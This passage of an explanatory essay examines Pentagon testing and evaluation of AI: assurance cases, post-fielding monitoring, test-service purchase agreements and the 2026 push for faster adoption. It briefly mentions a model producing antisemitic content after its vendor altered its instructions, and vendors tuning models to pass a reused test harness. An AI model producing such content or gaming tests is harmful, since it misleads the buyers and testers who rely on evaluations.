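| An analyst can stop the boxes at any time | The test used the same software, network and workload as the mission | Timed attempts during operational tests |
| These claims stay true after fielding | The team will notice changes in the model or the route before they do serious harm | A monitoring plan, with error rates that trigger a new test |

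A case can fail in the middle column even when all its numbers are correct. If the held-back video dates from summer, the error counts are weak evidence of how the system performs in winter, and a reviewer can reject the argument for that reason. The team then has to collect winter video or limit the claim to summer. This kind of gap is harder to find in a plain list of test scores.

### Proof or persuasion

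The risk of tailoring evidence to each audience is that an office can choose whatever is most likely to win that audience over. It could tell the soldier about the detector's success in the desert, show the buyer the overall miss rate, and give the ally a description of the careful process. All of this could be true without anyone learning how the detector performs on farmland.

The department also wants people to adopt AI. Johnson's 2025 slides carry the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First" and describe warfighters' trust as a catalyst for adoption. Even the definitions used by Kapusta and colleagues leave some room for persuasion. They define assurance as *grounds* for sufficient confidence, but they call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders *have* that confidence and have accepted the case. A convincing but mistaken case could therefore give stakeholders confidence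 without sufficient grounds for it.

Tailoring the case to each audience is still defensible, because a soldier given the buyer's full report would probably not read it. The safeguard is to base every version on the same claims and include the failures and untested conditions that matter to that audience's decision. Kapusta and colleagues support part of this with their principle of transparency, which requires that testers, operators and senior officials be able to see how the developers justify a claim and which data they used. Secrecy will limit what allies can see, so a reviewer with full access who is independent of the program could check that the allies' version leaves out nothing important.

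The office could also test its own briefings by having analysts judge a set of boxes before and after hearing the argument for the detector. The briefing has informed them if they then accept more correct boxes and fewer wrong ones, but has only persuaded them if they accept more of both.

### The 2025 guidebook and testing after fielding

Pinelis's four tests were kept after she left. The 2025 guidebook adopts the CDAO's division of testing into models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing, which is her 2021 list with the middle two reversed. The scheme may not have been hers alone, but what was on her office's slides is now advice for test teams across the department.

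The guidebook places more emphasis on what the four tests can't cover. It concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components and calls for evaluations to use a wider range of evidence, including assurance cases. Its list of goals for responsible AI includes the principles *reliable*, *traceable* and *governable* but not *equitable*, although it tells testers elsewhere to look for unwanted bias in data. It also states that accountability for using a system is not a testing function, which fits Pinelis's view that much of responsible AI is other people's job.

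The largest addition was testing after fielding. Pinelis had said in 2020 that "continuous testing and development must take place", according to MeriTalk, and in her 2021 slides she called for "cradle-to-grave" testing. But none of her four tests was specifically for systems already in use. In August 2022, Elliott presented testing during deployment as a new part of the office's work. He said it was needed because developers would keep updating the software, incoming data would drift away from the training data, and adversaries would adapt to a system's weaknesses. In his slides, he still asked how to equip fielded systems for monitoring and when to intervene.

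The guidebook covers some of this. Its four steps are to evaluate the data, the model and the complete system, and then to track the system once it is fielded. Testers and users should agree on performance levels that trigger action, and programs should keep the people, tools and data they need to retrain and retest. For the vehicle detector, analysts could check a random sample of video each week and count the misses in each region. If farmers began covering their trucks against the sun, the count would miss the change unless the sample included video without boxes, because boxes show only what the model detected.

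## Buying AI and deciding when it is ready

A military office can have money for testing and a company ready to do the work, but no contract to pay for it through. In February 2021 Pinelis linked this problem to the "valley of death", the gap between a promising technology and a system that troops use. Vendors needed a connection to the warfighter, she told an industry webinar, and "that connection is funding and that connection is a contract vehicle", according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The JAIC was then moving from building its own products to helping the rest of the department adopt AI, so most of the systems that needed testing would belong to offices she did not run.

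### A standing agreement with testers

The JAIC's remedy was a set of blanket purchase agreements. The government vets a company and settles the general terms once, and an office can then order a specific job without starting over. Edwards (2021), in *DOD issues potential 250M AI evaluation support contract RFP*, reported that the JAIC first expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements worth up to $249.5 million in total, with five years for placing orders. It ended up with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses. The JAIC's official notice limited each agreement to $15 million. If every vendor reached that limit, the total would be almost $1.2 billion, so orders would reach the overall ceiling long before that.

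Any federal agency can use the agreements without a fee, according to *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, a page from Tradewinds, the department's AI purchasing program. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a one-page guide for buyers, lists all four kinds of test that Pinelis named, along with data sets and test harnesses. CDAO expected an order to take less than 90 days. It also offered buyers help with intellectual property. If the testing company keeps the rights to its marked video, the office may be unable to rerun the test when the model changes or have a second company check the result.

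The agreements make independent testing easier to buy, but no office has to buy it. It is also unclear how much testing they produced. HigherGov's *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, a database record for the vendor Scale AI, lists 0% of the $249 million ceiling as used. That figure may be rounded or cover only Scale's orders, so it is weak evidence that the other agreements went unused. The record also shows the department extended the ordering period by a year, to 27 January 2027.

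### Vendors' models and the harness

Testing can also help an office decide what to buy. If the office tests every vendor's model on the same data with the same measures, it doesn't have to compare the vendors' demonstrations. At Project Maven, Pinelis set up a framework for evaluating models that vendors submitted. Scale AI traces the CDAO's AI assurance branch to that work in its summary of an interview with her.

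A harness makes such a comparison quick to repeat. By August 2020 the JAIC had bought "a couple of test harnesses", Pinelis said in remarks reported by Nextgov.

Letting vendors resubmit their models raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. In a hypothetical example, the vehicle detector may miss at most 10% of vehicles, and the harness contains 500. A model with a true miss rate of 12% has about a 9% chance of passing. If a company submits ten such models and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is over 60%. Versions of one model share many errors, which lowers that chance, but the company also learns from each result how to tune its model to the test. A buyer can protect itself by running the final version once on video that the harness has never used.

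### Putting the principles into purchases

The JAIC's acting director said in May 2020 that the department had begun that year to include the principles in its requests for proposals, according to MeriTalk. Any bidder can easily promise to be equitable, so a useful contract also has to specify what the company will deliver and what happens if the product falls short.

The JAIC took up that problem in 2021. In June it published its *Request for Information (RFI) Release* (2021), asking companies and experts about tools and services for responsible AI. In July it announced a Responsible AI Procurement pilot, with support from the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute. ExecutiveGov reported that Alka Patel, who led the JAIC's ethics work, called a responsible procurement process "essential for creating the necessary safeguards". The JAIC expected the pilot to inform clear guidance for buyers.

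Neither organization seems to have published the results. The Responsible AI Institute says the JAIC chose it to help devise new procurement strategies, which confirms its role but not that any contract changed. Patel left within months. A year after the pilot began, the department again set out to develop acquisition resources and tools for responsible AI, so the pilot had probably not produced a finished set.

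That task was part of the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 47-page plan that the department released in June 2022. It has 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office. DefenseScoop lists requirements validation among the plan's six areas, along with product and acquisition. The main requirements task was to change how the department sets requirements, using a memorandum from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers that reviews what the forces ask for. If this worked, testers would receive testable requirements for responsible AI without having to ask each program for them. The plan also called for independent testing, real-time monitoring and a strategy for working with Congress.

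Almost four years later, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) attributes that figure to CDAO records cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Fast enough

In 2020 Pinelis wanted "testing at the speed of relevance", according to MeriTalk, so that results would arrive while the system was still useful. At a CSIS event in June 2022, she also said the department would never field a system quickly without ensuring that it was safe, secure and effective. The department needed to be better and "fast enough", she said, but not the fastest. She called the responsible AI guidelines an "asymmetric advantage" over adversaries.

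The two positions are compatible if testing starts early, because finding a fault in the second week saves time. They conflict when a finished system is waiting for its last test and troops want it now. What counts as fast enough then depends on what the enemy is doing, which commanders usually know better than testers.

Gregory Allen, a former JAIC strategy director who had moved to CSIS, gave her view some support. He told the outlet that the department generally lacked mature procedures for proving that AI met safety standards, and that investing in testing early would prevent a bottleneck later. The department was still considering whether to create a separate review for responsible AI. Allen wanted to build responsible AI into existing processes, such as safety standards and legal reviews of weapons, rather than add it on top of them. Programs would then avoid waiting for another review,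 and the work would go to reviewers whose decisions already count. But any cut to the existing reviews would also weaken the checks on AI.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution doubted that the department had the infrastructure for shared repositories and workspaces. She said they require the cloud and do not work if data are siloed and access to open applications is restricted. Later evidence partly supports her. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent had a different problem, because vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. A contract that required the records might fix that, but better infrastructure would not.

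### The expectation of August 2020

In August 2020, Pinelis expected the department to hold off on broader uses of AI until it could test systems against its ethical principles. According to Nextgov, the department was then using AI mainly to make tedious processes more efficient.

By May 2026 more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had already used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). The same article cites a Washington Post report that the military used the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude in the war in Iran, and that the two systems suggested hundreds of targets.

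Methods for checking the principles had improved since 2020, but programs did not use them consistently. When GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after fielding, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers make it hard to believe that the department settled the testing question before it moved on.

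In 2025, the Pentagon halved its main office for overseeing operational tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, said the cut "speaks for itself" when responding to CDAO contracts for four commercial AI models. She argued that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the timescales of those contracts, and that public evaluation results suggested the models would not meet the usual thresholds for critical military uses.

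A contract award comes before the decision to field a model, so a fast award doesn't prove that the models would go untested. Khlaaf also accepted that some experiments and research projects might not need a full assessment. Her strongest example was Grok, xAI's model, which produced antisemitic content after the company changed its standing instructions. A vendor can change a model's behavior in this way after the government has tested it, so a buyer needs enough testers to repeat the evaluation and a contract that requires notice of such changes.

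### The department's case for speed

Secretary Pete Hegseth made the opposing case on 9 January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), often called the AI Acceleration Strategy. He argued that military AI is a race, and that commercial models improve so quickly that troops cannot rely on versions that are months or years old. He therefore considered moving too slowly more dangerous than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and wanted to measure success by putting AI in operators' hands and collecting feedback within days.

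Delay does have drawbacks. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, called the department's access to leading commercial models "long overdue". In June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

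Whether feedback from the field can replace a test depends on how quickly users notice a bad system. In a hypothetical example, 100 convoys a month use the supply route, and analysts working alone miss 20. A new detector has a 70% chance of cutting that number to 12 and a 30% chance of raising it to 40. A two-month test would show whether the detector helps or makes things worse.

| Choice | Expected change in overlooked convoys over a year |
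|---|---|
| Field at once, and never notice a bad detector | About 5 more |
| Field at once, and withdraw a bad detector after one month | About 61 fewer |
| Test for two months, and field only a good detector | 56 fewer |

Hegseth's approach does better here if the unit notices a bad detector within about eight weeks. Staff could plausibly notice faults that quickly in software that drafts orders, since they can read the drafts. Analysts are much less likely to do so with the vehicle detector, because they do not know which convoys they overlooked. The calculation also treats all errors as reversible, but an error that leads someone to fire at a family's car is not.

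The strategy's second problem is timing. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Under the JAIC's purchasing agreements, ordering an independent test could alone take up to 90 days. The department could test a new model in time with a harness it already has under contract, so Pinelis's automated testing suits the strategy better than the strategy's language about blockers suggests. Tests with users and realistic missions are much harder to fit into 30 days.

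### Are the five principles still in force?

As far as official documents show, the principles were still in force in October 2026. Hegseth neither revoked nor mentioned them in the strategy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, describes Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles" and treats the 2022 plan as current guidance. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give its Responsible AI council a charter and to address the shortage of responsible AI staff. In its undated *Pathway to AI Readiness*, the CDAO also asks components how they ensure that AI systems align with the ethical principles.

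Hegseth did change what the department means by "Responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also gave the department 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity as another primary criterion for buying models. In a sense this applies Pinelis's method to a different value, since someone has to turn "objective" into a test. The department's contracting policy chief followed with guidance to acquisition leaders in October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

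Hegseth also wanted models free from company usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and ordered that AI service contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. In March the department listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk over a dispute about such limits, and the company sued. The new language makes the department's own principles more important, because a vendor can no longer refuse a lawful but unwise use. For example, using the vehicle detector at night may be legal, but it would violate the *reliable* principle if the department had defined and tested the system only for daylight use.

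However, the principles are fairly easy to set aside. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets built on them were "not a department instruction". A defense secretary adopted the principles by memorandum, which a later secretary could withdraw. Hegseth has ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy. Enforcement also needs staff, and only three of the ten authorized Responsible AI positions were filled in February 2026.

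Outsiders may find it harder to follow any changes. In November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts asked for more of the public information the CDAO used to provide.

### A call for enforced testing

Pinelis has since asked for stronger rules, saying on a panel at the TechNet Emergence conference in Reston, Virginia, that the government should enforce a set of testing policies for AI, according to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*. The article has no full date, but the panel probably took place after the 2025 cut because another speaker referred to a reduced test organization.

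Her technical advice had changed little. Developers should test models early, before they build on mistakes, and then test often and repeatably. She also asked for ways to store test data and for live, virtual and constructive simulations, which combine real forces, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. The emphasis on enforcement was newer, as in 2020 she had stressed that her organization did not dictate AI policy.

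On the same panel, Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former Navy fighter pilot, called putting generative AI inside a weapon "the dumbest idea I have ever heard", especially if no part of the government could check that it met basic requirements. She said that during her time in the Navy, 36 fighter pilots died in three years because of problems that testing could have detected. The Navy already had test organizations then, so the deaths are a stronger argument for good testing than for any particular size of office.

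Cummings wanted the department to rebuild its capacity to test, while Pinelis wanted it to enforce testing policies. Each depends on the other, because programs cannot follow a testing rule if nobody is available to run the tests, and even a well-staffed test office can do little if programs are free to skip testing. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive any testing policy the department adopts on its own, so Congress would probably have to write the requirement into law.
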